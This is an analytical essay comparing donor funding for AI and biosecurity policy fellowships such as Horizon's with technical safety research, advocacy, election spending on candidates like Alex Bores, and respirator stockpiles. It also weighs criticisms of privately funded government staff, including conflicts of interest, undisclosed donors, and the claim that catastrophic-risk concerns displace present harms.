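A fellowship can lower risk and still be a poor use of money if the same sum would lower risk more elsewhere. The main alternatives are technical AI safety research, think-tank research, direct advocacy, election spending, and physical protection against pandemics, such as masks and clean air.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

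Funders in this field usually rank problems with three tests: importance (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how little is spent on it) and tractability (how far extra effort helps). Multiplied together, the tests estimate what one more dollar would achieve:

good per dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per dollar)

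Funding policy talent does well on importance because governments hold powers over AI and biotechnology that nobody else has. But competing uses of the money aim to prevent the same catastrophes, so importance is little help in choosing between them.

Policy talent and the other uses of the money differ more in neglectedness, though the comparison depends on which organizations a funder counts. Horizon spent $5.24 million in 2024, so another $1 million would have increased its budget by 19%. If the funder also counts AAAS's 281 fellows and the science team at the Government Accountability Office, the same $1 million is a tiny addition.

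The case for funding policy talent is weakest on tractability. Programmes can clearly find and place people, but most of the evidence that those people change decisions comes from studies of other kinds of staff.

### Why the last grant matters more than the average one

A programme's average result includes its best early choices. A donor today can only pay for whatever the programme does next.

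Suppose a programme ranks 30 applicants correctly. The top ten would each reduce the risk of catastrophe by 3 in a million, the next ten by 1 in a million and the last ten by 0.2 in a million. If the programme funds all 30 at the 2022 cost of $191,000 per fellow, it removes a basis point of risk for about $13.7 million on average. Its annual report would show only this average, but a donor who pays for the last ten would be spending about $96 million per basis point.

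*Where I Am Donating in 2025* suggests, as a rough rule, that a cause's cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the money already invested in it. Under that rule, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in a cause that receives $10 million a year as in an equally important and tractable cause that receives $100 million. The author favoured work on how AI will affect animals for this reason, despite thinking that misaligned AI was the more probable danger.

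The value of a gift also depends on other donors' plans. If Coefficient Giving intends to cover whatever Horizon needs, a $100,000 gift from someone else lets Coefficient Giving contribute $100,000 less. In effect, the gift pays for Coefficient Giving's least promising grant. Founders Pledge tells donors that more money for Horizon need not displace other funders, but gives no figures to support this.

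### What Coefficient Giving spends

Coefficient Giving reports that its AI governance and policy team directed more than $140 million in 2025. It expects its global catastrophic risks division, which also covers technical AI safety and biosecurity, to direct about $1 billion in 2026. That is roughly as much as the organisation recommended across all its causes in 2025, including global health and farm animal welfare.

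Coefficient Giving does not publish enough information to determine the share that goes to policy talent. Good Ventures' recorded grants to Horizon averaged $3.9 million a year from 2022 to 2024, less than 3% of the governance team's 2025 total. The Horizon figure leaves out a lot of other relevant funding. A separate capacity-building team pays for training and mentorship, the biosecurity team pays for field-building, and think-tank grants train people as well as producing research. The governance team's call for proposals, as summarised in *Request for Proposals*, invited applications for research, training and general support together.

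Policy grants are easy to undercount. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, searched for the word "policy" among 158 grants in Coefficient Giving's AI fund for 2025 and identified only three as policy work. A commenter listed five more policy grants, each above $1 million, including one to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The post's author admitted that the keyword search was not a robust method.

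### What a shortage of people implies

Coefficient Giving also says that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding". "People" here refers to its own grantmakers, each responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, so the quote is not evidence that Senate offices lack AI experts or that fellowships lack good applicants.

The work involved in making each grant affects which talent programmes get funded. Capacity-building grants average around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), so a grantmaker would need to make about 33 of them to give away $10 million. Two or three grants to an established fellowship would give away the same amount with much less work. Large organisations therefore have an advantage unrelated to how much good they do per dollar, and a small donor with time to investigate may find better opportunities among programmes too small for Coefficient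 Giving to examine.

If the whole field is short of people, grants that bring in newcomers become more valuable, while grants used to outbid another employer for the same person mostly raise salaries. Coefficient Giving is one of the employers competing for these people, and it particularly wants grantmakers with experience in government or at think tanks, which many former fellows have. Someone who leaves a Senate committee to direct $10 million a year in grants may well do more good in the new job, but the donor who paid for their fellowship was hoping for a government career.

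The shortage is also uneven. One person who replied to *Stop donating to AI safety research* had five or six years' experience in advocacy and lobbying, but had seen only one or two suitable jobs in Britain in the previous six to twelve months. Advocacy, at least, may be short of money for salaries rather than people.

### The options side by side

| Use of money | Speed | Cost | What a donor can measure | Dependence on politics | Room for more money |
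|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy talent | Months for an experienced official, years for a beginner | $190,000–$250,000 per fellow in 2022–24 | Placements and later jobs, rarely influence | Medium, since an office must want the fellow | Limited by good applicants and useful offices |
| Technical AI safety research | Months to decades | $30 million or more for a large organisation | Papers and test results, sometimes adoption | Low if companies adopt results willingly | Large, but already well funded |
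| Think-tank research | Months to years | About $290,000 per staff member a year | Reports, and staff who join government | Medium | Moderate |
| Direct advocacy | Weeks to years | $310,000 for one group's lobbying in 2025 | Meetings, sponsors and votes | High | Large compared with current spending |
| Election spending | Fixed by the calendar | $85,000–$350,000 per percentage point in one race | Results, but not what the money changed | Very high | Large overall, small in any one good race |
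| Masks and clean air | Months to years to prepare | Varies by product | Filtration, stocks and delivery | Low | Large |

The think-tank figure is a rough estimate based on the Georgetown centre's funding of about $100 million over seven years and its staff of about 50. A researcher there costs about as much as a fellow, so cost is a poor reason to prefer either. A researcher's reports can help more offices than a fellow can, but staff in those offices might not read them.

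### Technical AI safety research

Technical research already receives far more money than policy fellowships do. *Stop donating to AI safety research* reports that MATS, a research training programme, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised more than $30 million from several funders. Each sum is more than five times what Horizon spent in 2024.

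The main dispute is whether AI companies will use the results of safety research. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that without legislation every safety advance is optional, and that companies will ignore any that slow them down or reduce their profits. A commenter on one of Green-Lowe's posts, discussed below, disagreed, arguing that companies will adopt any solution that isn't too expensive because unsafe AI is bad for business.

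Both are probably right, but about different kinds of research. A developer will gladly use a cheap method that makes models more reliable, but is much less likely to delay a profitable release because researchers recommend six more months of testing. The first kind of research can work without government help, while the second depends on officials who understand it and can require developers to follow its recommendations.

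### Masks, clean air and other physical protection

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team funds protective equipment, outbreak detection, and "biohardening", which means making buildings and other places harder for pathogens to spread through. A well-fitting respirator filters out airborne particles whatever pathogen they carry, so unlike a vaccine, it works against a virus nobody has identified yet. It also doesn't depend on finding the person who made the virus.

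Stockpiling respirators is the easiest option to measure. A laboratory can test how well a respirator filters, and an auditor can count how many are in a warehouse. A year of salaries and stipends for 35 standard Horizon fellows costs $5.25 million. At a hypothetical $20 each, the same money would buy about 262,000 reusable respirators. Those might protect a large city's essential workers if the respirators arrive in time and fit, and if the workers wear them.

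Meeting those conditions would still depend partly on politics. A government would probably have to decide who gets the masks, and building codes would do more for clean air than any private donor could. The equipment also wouldn't protect against a loss of control over AI, unless the AI used a pathogen. But a donor who worries mainly about an engineered pandemic and doubts that Congress will act has good reason to choose equipment over fellowships.

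Coefficient Giving has said its biosecurity team wants to spend more and faster, so physical protection probably has room for more money. Physical protection would be easier to compare with fellowships if funders published the cost of protecting one person.

### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that lost the support of most of the field's institutional donors. In a 2025 series of posts, outlined in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that those donors fund too much research and too little advocacy.

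He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He based the count on organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and kept the list of names private. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs.

Green-Lowe thinks the ratio should be reversed. Support workers make core workers more productive, so their value depends on how many core workers there are. A surveyor is a good investment on a site with 1,000 builders but a bad one on a site with two. In AI governance, he considers government decisions the central task. Advocates who try to change those decisions are one step away, people who draft policies are two, and commentary on other people's proposals is three. General papers that support no particular policy are four steps away, and he thinks much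 of the field's research is of this kind.

*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (Green-Lowe, 2025) answers three reasons for waiting: that nobody knows which policies are good, that the field hasn't learned how to advocate, and that it lacks senior politicians. On the first point, Green-Lowe accepts that uncertainty made sense in 2021, when Muehlhauser described it, but thinks the basic answer is now clearly that a company should have to consult somebody else, such as an insurer, auditor or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He believes funders can solve the other two problems with money and flexibility.

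His argument is strongest for simple measures. Protecting employees who report dangers is unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe, and another five years of research probably wouldn't change that judgement. His argument is much weaker for chip export controls. Well-informed people disagree about whether these controls help at all, and more advocates would make them more likely to be adopted without improving them.

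Green-Lowe's staffing count also excluded government employees and organisations that mainly recruit people, but it classed anyone with the job title "fellow" at a think tank as a researcher. A Horizon fellow at Brookings would therefore add to the surplus he complains about, while one in the Senate would not be counted. By his own ranking, a Senate aide works closer to the central task than an advocate does. His figures support moving money from think-tank placements to advocacy, but they don't support cutting placements in Congress.

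Coefficient Giving may be moving partly in his direction. In its 2026 job notice, it sought people to build cross-party coalitions and to fund or run advocacy campaigns, as well as specialists in technical policy.

### The case for funding candidates

Some donors go further and fund the campaigns of candidates who already care about catastrophic risk. The best-documented example is Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He announced a run for Congress on 20 October 2025. The same day, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) called his campaign one of the best opportunities to reduce existential risk from AI.

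Neyman first estimated what it would cost to change the result:

1. Bores had a 1.6% chance of losing the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. Each extra vote would cost $300 in advertising, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000.
3. Money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because early fundraising attracts endorsements.
4. Large donations might provoke more spending by opponents, so he took off 10%.

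Together these imply that $300,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 3.6 percentage points. That is $83,000 per point, close to Neyman's figure of $85,000.

Neyman then estimated how much a victory would reduce existential risk. He assumed that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would reduce it by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for a tenth of that, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold a higher office. This gives a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, or two basis points.

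At $85,000 per point, a certain victory would notionally cost $8.5 million, or $4.25 million per basis point. That is about a third of the $12.8 million in the most optimistic estimate for a fellow, and below the $5.4 million threshold for eager funding in one published analysis.

Neyman guessed that a donor could create one additional career in AI governance for $500,000 to $1 million, so $8.5 million would pay for about ten. He thought ten such careers were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less. His cost estimate is consistent with the fellowship figures. At $191,000 per fellow, with three in ten entering policy because of the programme, each additional career costs about $640,000.

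Michael Dickens's *Epistemic Spot Check* rebuilt the first half of the model and broadly agreed with it. But his middle range for the cost of one percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000, much wider than Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000, mainly because the cost of an extra vote is so uncertain. He also thought the model should subtract more than 10% for the opposing money that donations might provoke. Dickens didn't model the estimate's weakest step, from winning a seat to lowering risk. If Bores would have made Congress 0.2% better instead of 2%, the cost rises to $42.5 million per basis point.

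#### How the price rose

Six months later, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) put Bores's chance of winning at 30%, up from 20%. But he now expected a $3,500 donation to add about five votes, down from 12, and to raise that chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, raising it by a full point would cost close to $350,000, four times the original estimate.

The bonus for early money no longer applied, Bores had raised more than Neyman expected, and outside groups were spending heavily. At Neyman's original value for a victory, the cost had reached about $17.5 million per basis point, which is more than the optimistic estimate for a fellow. He thought the benefits of a victory had grown too, and he still rated the campaign above every other option. But a donor who relied on the October figure in April would have overestimated their donation's effect on the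 race about fourfold.

#### What happened in the race

Bores lost in June by about 5,000 votes, and AI groups spent nearly $30 million on the race, according to The Information. His loss is consistent with a forecast that gave him a 30% chance, but it tests some of the assumptions.

At April's price of $700 per vote, 5,000 votes would have cost $3.5 million. Public First, a political network that supports stricter AI rules and has backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million on his behalf, which should have added more than 21,000 votes at that price. Perhaps it did, and he would otherwise have lost badly, but it seems at least as likely that votes became much more expensive as the spending grew.

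The value of swinging a race also depends on who would otherwise win. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. If Lasher votes much as Bores would have, a donor who swung the race to Bores would have gained little on AI.

The opposing network, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation and has backing from OpenAI's president and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It spent about $8 million against Bores. Neyman believed it mainly hoped to frighten other legislators, and that the attacks had improved Bores's chances by bringing him press coverage. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against attributing his defeat simply to the group's spending.

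### What the November 2026 elections showed

By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. An independent tracker that Stan cites gives a lower total of $79 million for AI groups across 68 House and Senate seats.

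Those win rates, 59% and 85%, are nearly useless for judging what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores.

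AI political spending had poor results in close general elections. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. A national swing to the Democrats probably explains much of this, and no donor could have protected candidates from it.

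Campaign spending also didn't reliably win candidates' agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Election donors got their best result when Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with help from Public First. Neyman had recommended Wiener as the next-best candidate after Bores. Both will arrive with knowledge of AI and will have a vote in the House, which no fellow has.

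Public First spent $6.3 million for each of its ten victories, roughly the cost of 25 to 33 Horizon fellows. Its spending surely didn't decide all ten races, so each victory it did decide cost more. A donor can reasonably value one committed legislator above 30 junior staff, but the election results don't show that the money produced many such legislators.

### Replies to the advocates and election donors

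#### Someone has to understand the message

An advocate's argument works better when the person listening can assess it. Green-Lowe's own experience supports this. In late 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later he met a House member who didn't know that people can't easily interpret how large language models work.

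He tells these stories to show how much a conversation over coffee can achieve, but they equally support employing someone in the office who already knows the subject.

#### The law limits what charities can do

American 501(c)(3) charities can lobby only to a limited extent and cannot take part in election campaigns. 501(c)(4) groups can lobby without limit, but donations to them aren't tax-deductible, and most private foundations can't easily fund them. *Stop donating to AI safety research* says Coefficient Giving can fund these groups but worries about its reputation. The post identifies only one notable example, a $3 million grant to the advocacy group ARI in 2024.

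The post concludes that individual donors should fill this gap. The safety group with the largest 501(c)(4) lobbying budget spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, less than the cost of two fellows in Horizon's trial cohort. By the post's calculation, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity pays about $659,000 after federal tax. Gifts to a lobbying group aren't deductible, so the same personal cost would provide only $659,000 to the group, which would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

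That standard is quite easy to meet if the author is right about how little lobbying money there is. The post also repeats an adviser's estimate, which the author had not verified, that political donations do five times as much good as the best lobbying groups. After the November results, that estimate looks hard to defend as a general rule.

A commenter on the post thought the divide between research and advocacy mattered more than tax status, because several charities that campaign on AI risk are also short of money. A donor who needs a tax deduction can still support advocacy by giving to these charities.

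#### Partisan money can close doors

Political donations in the United States are public. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* warns that a gift to one party can make it hard to get some government jobs when the other party is in power. Neyman advised against small donations, such as $250, for most AI policy researchers with no recent record of giving to Democrats.

For a rough calculation, suppose 100 people who might otherwise enter government each gave Bores $3,500 in April 2026. Their $350,000 would have raised his chance of winning by about one percentage point, which would reduce risk by 0.02 basis points at Neyman's value for a victory. With the optimistic inputs for a fellow, five years in a relevant government post reduce risk by 0.05 basis points. The donations would therefore have done more harm than good if they kept even one of the 100 out of such a post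 and nobody equally good took it. With the pessimistic inputs, they would have had to keep four people out of such posts to cancel the benefit.

Advocacy can also make a subject partisan. One commenter on Green-Lowe's post argued that the Biden administration's adoption of some AI safety proposals was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weaker than that, but agreed that relying on a single party's executive order had been careless. He recommends endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties, which is sensible but rules out moving quickly when one party refuses to take part.

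### How the options depend on one another

Most of these options achieve little on their own. *Position* (2024) argues that governments can't implement current proposals for AI regulation without targeted technical research and closer work between researchers and policymakers. For example, a law that requires safety tests won't work if nobody has invented a good test.

Suppose a useful law needs a willing sponsor, an aide who can get the text right and enough outside pressure to bring it to a vote. If the chances of having these are 80%, 20% and 50% respectively, the chance of having all three is 8%. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of a sponsor raises the total to 9%. Adding them to the chance of enough pressure raises it to 9.6%, and adding them to the chance of a capable aide raises it to 12%. If each improvement costs the same, funders should spend the next dollar on whichever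 of the three is scarcest, and move on once it is no longer scarce.

The options also overlap in practice. Neyman later joined other donors to look for the best uses of money. *My working group on the best donation opportunities* (2025) lists three main categories, which are supporting candidates who champion AI safety, raising the chance that competent and wise people make the most important decisions, and educating decision-makers about catastrophic risk. Policy fellowships could contribute to the last two.

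The November elections made fellows and candidates directly complementary. Democrats won control of the House, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that some members want to use their new power against large technology companies. That enthusiasm can produce badly designed laws as easily as good ones. New members and committee chairs will need staff in early 2027, shortly before Horizon's next cohort starts looking for hosts.

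### Where the next dollar should go

Policy talent should get the next dollar when a capable person would otherwise stay out of government and an office with real authority over AI or biotechnology wants them. The programme should also show that it would spend the money soon, which was doubtful for Horizon at the end of 2024. Early 2027 is a good time to place people in the House, but a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature, so donors should fund fellows whom both parties will accept.

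Advocacy is the better use of money when a good bill is already written and mainly lacks votes. Mandatory screening of DNA orders is close to that point, with bills in both chambers and support from AI companies. Another fellow who understands DNA synthesis would probably add less than another person who can persuade undecided legislators.

The money is better spent on think-tank research when informed people disagree about whether a policy helps, as they do over chip exports, and on technical research when developers would adopt the result voluntarily or when the donor thinks Congress will act too late to matter.

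Election spending is a reasonable choice for an individual who doesn't expect to want a government job and gives early. The candidate should have a record in office and a rival who would vote very differently. In *Coming around to political donations*, Kaufman (2026) similarly concludes from an earlier unsuccessful campaign that donors should check early whether the candidate appeals to voters, and that previous election to local office is a useful sign. With the 2026 elections over, few such opportunities will appear before the 2028 primaries.

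Donors also differ in what they can legally fund. A large foundation can fund fellowships and research but not candidates, and it can support lobbying only with difficulty. An individual can fund all of these. An individual who cares about policy will often do more by supporting advocacy that foundations avoid, unless foundations leave good fellowships unfunded.

Physical protection is the best use of the next dollar for donors who mainly fear a pandemic and want to be able to check what their money bought. It is also a sensible hedge for donors who already fund policy work, because stockpiled respirators remain useful even if no legislation passes.

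## Objections to privately funded staff in government

Critics make four complaints about donor-funded fellowships. Some say that funders stand to gain from the rules their fellows help to write. Others say that the public can't see who is paying, or think the money makes officials worry about the wrong dangers. The broadest complaint is that rich people shouldn't have this kind of influence over a government, however good their intentions. A programme can answer one of these complaints without answering the others. For example, publishing a complete donor list shows the public who is paying, but doesn't remove the conflict of interest if a donor owns shares in an AI company.

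### The Politico investigation

Most of these complaints reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. That spring, Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million to spend on AI and biosecurity work at Jason Matheny's discretion. The Horizon fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI, and Blumenthal was planning a licensing system for companies like it.

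A few days later, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That overstates the secrecy, since much of Politico's evidence came from Horizon's own website, which named the fellows and where they worked. But few people outside the field had connected these facts, and several of the offices would say little about what their fellows did.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that the funder took no active part in screening, training or placing Horizon's fellows, even while Horizon's founders were working as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

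### Conflict of interest

Open Philanthropy and its donors had close ties to two leading AI companies when Politico investigated:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Dustin Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016.
- Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board.
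- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at one point also sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. He said they also should not draft laws or brief members on subjects where their funder could gain. He described Horizon's programme as the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress.

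Licensing is the best example for the critics' case. Suppose a licence to build advanced AI costs $20 million in testing and legal work. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up hoping to compete might give up. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would instead burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller firms, whose systems are less dangerous. He is right about firms that never build a model large enough to need a licence, but not about those that want to.

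Levine also called the idea that money motivated the funders or their grantees "misguided". He said that the OpenAI grant was not an equity investment and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. That is a good answer to the charge of greed, but a weaker conflict remains, because if the shares do well, Moskovitz will have more to give to causes he clearly cares about.

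Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the charge. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing, so a fellow who promoted it would not have been doing what Anthropic wanted. Promoting licensing would have suited Altman, who supported it, but Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant rather than made an investment.

Horizon's main defence, which it gave to the Washington Examiner, is that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". This is probably true, and it makes it hard for a donor to order a favour. But conflict-of-interest rules don't usually depend on whether anyone gave orders. A federal judge who owns shares in a company, for example, must step aside from its case even if nobody has told her how to rule.

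Stretton's standard covers both policy and financial interests, but only a rule about financial interests is workable. If any policy interest disqualified a fellow, a health foundation's fellows couldn't work on health, and the Robert Wood Johnson programme would have been ruled out from its start in 1973. The House already has something close to a financial-interest rule in its guidance against giving fellows work that benefits the sponsor. The criminal ban in federal agencies covers a fellow's employer but doesn't appear to cover that employer's donors.

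Members of Congress work under looser rules. The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* found that at least 106 members' households held AI investments in September 2026, worth between $82.8 million and $325 million. At least 44 of those members sat on committees that handle AI legislation, and no law stops them from owning the shares. It would be odd to bar an aide from working on a bill because a donor owns part of Anthropic when the senator she advises may own part of Nvidia. Still, members have to disclose their holdings and face voters, and Moskovitz does neither, so the comparison better supports tightening the rules on members than leaving donors alone.

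The conflict of interest is real but modest. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reported a case of a fellow changing a bill in a way that helped a donor's investment. Evidence of such a case would make the conflict much more serious.

### Concealment

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money. He asked Politico's readers to imagine that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, had set up an arm's-length foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said.

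The comparison is uncomfortable for Horizon's supporters, many of whom would surely want to know about such a foundation. It also shows a weakness in the Senate's disclosure forms. A reader who sees "Horizon Institute for Public Service" on a form learns very little about who has an interest in the fellow's work.

#### Whether Horizon selects for beliefs

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both say they don't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found a document, which Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. The document also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included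 the passage.

The document makes the denials less reassuring, because its wording encourages sympathetic people to apply. It doesn't prove that selectors favoured believers, since a programme can welcome one kind of applicant without turning others away. Open Philanthropy also seems to have helped describe whom the fellowship was for, even if it left the choice of fellows to others.

There is evidence that the fellows disagree with one another. The Washington Examiner, which had no reason to favour the programme, reported that some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation. However, a few published dissenters don't show how common those views are among the fellows.

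Horizon could test whether its selectors favour people whose main concern is catastrophic risk by anonymously surveying everyone who applies. Suppose 40% of applicants call it their main concern. If about 40% of fellows do too, the selectors are neutral. If 80% of fellows do, the selectors favour that view, intentionally or not. If the figure is instead 80% in both groups, the slant comes from who hears about the programme, which Horizon could correct by recruiting elsewhere. An outside researcher should hold the answers so that nobody making selections can see them.

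#### Where the money comes from

In 2023 Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, didn't answer when Politico asked what share of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings have since put Good Ventures' share at 39%, but they don't name the donors behind most of the rest. About 59% of the money recorded in Grantable's compilation came through five organisations that manage accounts for other people. The filings also give little information about the purpose of the grants. The National Philanthropic Trust, for example, listed "HEALTH" as the purpose of the $7.5 million it gave to a programme for technology policy fellows.

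Horizon says it accepts no money from governments or companies and turns away donors who want to influence particular policies, according to fundsforNGOs, a fundraising website. These are good rules, but outsiders can't check whether Horizon follows them, because more than half of the recorded money comes from donors they can't identify. Donors often give through accounts that don't reveal their names for convenience or privacy, so nothing here suggests wrongdoing. But Skaggs asked for full disclosure, and three years later the public record falls well short of it.

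### Whether catastrophic risk displaces present harms

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who opposed licensing, worries that talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from problems AI already causes, including biased decisions, misinformation and weaker privacy. She told Politico that such talk would lead to policies that are "fundamentally inappropriate". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said the two sets of concerns might compete because Congress has so little time for technology that people feel they will get one chance to address AI before it moves on.

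He also questioned the risks themselves, asking what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. Those are reasonable questions for anyone who pays for advisers on the subject to answer. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but no one can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely.

#### How a shared outlook spreads

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how people worried about catastrophic AI risk formed a community. The researchers examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities both build the community and produce its knowledge, so moral convictions and factual claims reinforce each other. Members then take jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy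 organisations.

This helps explain how fellows could arrive in Washington with similar assumptions even if nobody screened them. Someone who found the subject through a careers website, read the forums and won an essay prize has already passed through several filters before applying. But the paper only describes a community and doesn't measure what its members changed once they were in government.

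#### Evidence on competing attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about an AI catastrophe makes people worry less about AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

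This is good evidence about public opinion and counts against the simplest form of Raji's argument, but it is weaker evidence about Congress. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee has limited time for hearings. If a committee holds six AI hearings a year and a fellow persuades the chair to spend two on engineered pathogens, only four remain for everything else. If the fellow's help lets the committee hold eight hearings, the other subjects lose nothing. That is quite possible because a fellow adds staff time, but a fellow can't add to the time members themselves have.

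Congress's record since 2023 shows little sign that concern about catastrophic risk has displaced other AI issues. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would require chatbots to verify users' ages, according to Transformer. The licensing plan that alarmed Raji has not become law. Perhaps Congress would have done more about bias and privacy without the catastrophic-risk network, but its failure to pass a general privacy law began well before Horizon existed.

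Some fellows do work on present harms. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on subjects including how to audit AI tools for equity, which is close to Raji's field.

#### The imbalance in money

The critics' complaint about resources is more convincing. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that donor-funded staff were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety, and one called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided". Groups concerned with civil rights, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, tried to respond with a briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023, which Senator Cory Booker attended. But Raji thought the other side was far better funded, and better coordinated because its members thought so much alike.

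A congressional office can get a free expert on engineered pandemics more easily than one on discriminatory hiring software. This shapes the advice Congress receives even if every fellow is fair. Withdrawing the pandemic experts wouldn't supply experts on hiring software, so the natural fix is for other foundations to fund fellows who specialise in present harms. Catastrophic-risk donors could also fund some at little cost, which would answer Raji better than another statement about diversity of views.

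### Whether donors should have this power at all

Some political philosophers would object even to a donor who owned no AI shares, published everything and turned out to be right about the risks. Rob Reich of Stanford argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation is a form of private power over public affairs. Voters can't remove its trustees, customers can't take their business elsewhere, and tax breaks make other taxpayers share the cost of the donor's choices. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can damage equality between citizens even when it does good, because it can let donors decide for other people what those people should decide together.

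Her argument applies well to some of the early case for this funding. When Open Philanthropy recommended the Georgetown grant, it hoped for officials who would worry more about AI accidents and arms races. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have one vote each, the same as a citizen who thinks officials already worry too much, but they can also fund the training of dozens of people who may advise the government for decades.

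Defenders usually reply that elected officials remain in charge. A senator chooses the fellow, supervises the work and can ignore every memo. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed fellows in only 15 congressional offices by late 2025, in a Congress of 535 voting members. This is a strong reply to the claim that donors are buying votes. It is less effective against the objection about free experts, because donors still decide which subjects offices can get free help with, even if they never influence a memo.

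Reich thinks foundations can justify their place in a democracy by trying long-term experiments that governments and companies won't risk, and then letting the public decide whether to adopt the results. The Horizon fellowship meets the first condition, and the Senate Commerce Committee's decision to hire its fellow is a small example of the second. But the precedent for wider adoption is discouraging, because the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation is still paying for its health fellowship after more than fifty years.

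#### AAAS, Schmidt and the technology companies

Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out to Politico that TechCongress and AAAS also place fellows in Congress. They are right that the philosophical objection can't apply to Horizon alone. But it applies more strongly to some programmes than others, and Horizon may not be the worst case.

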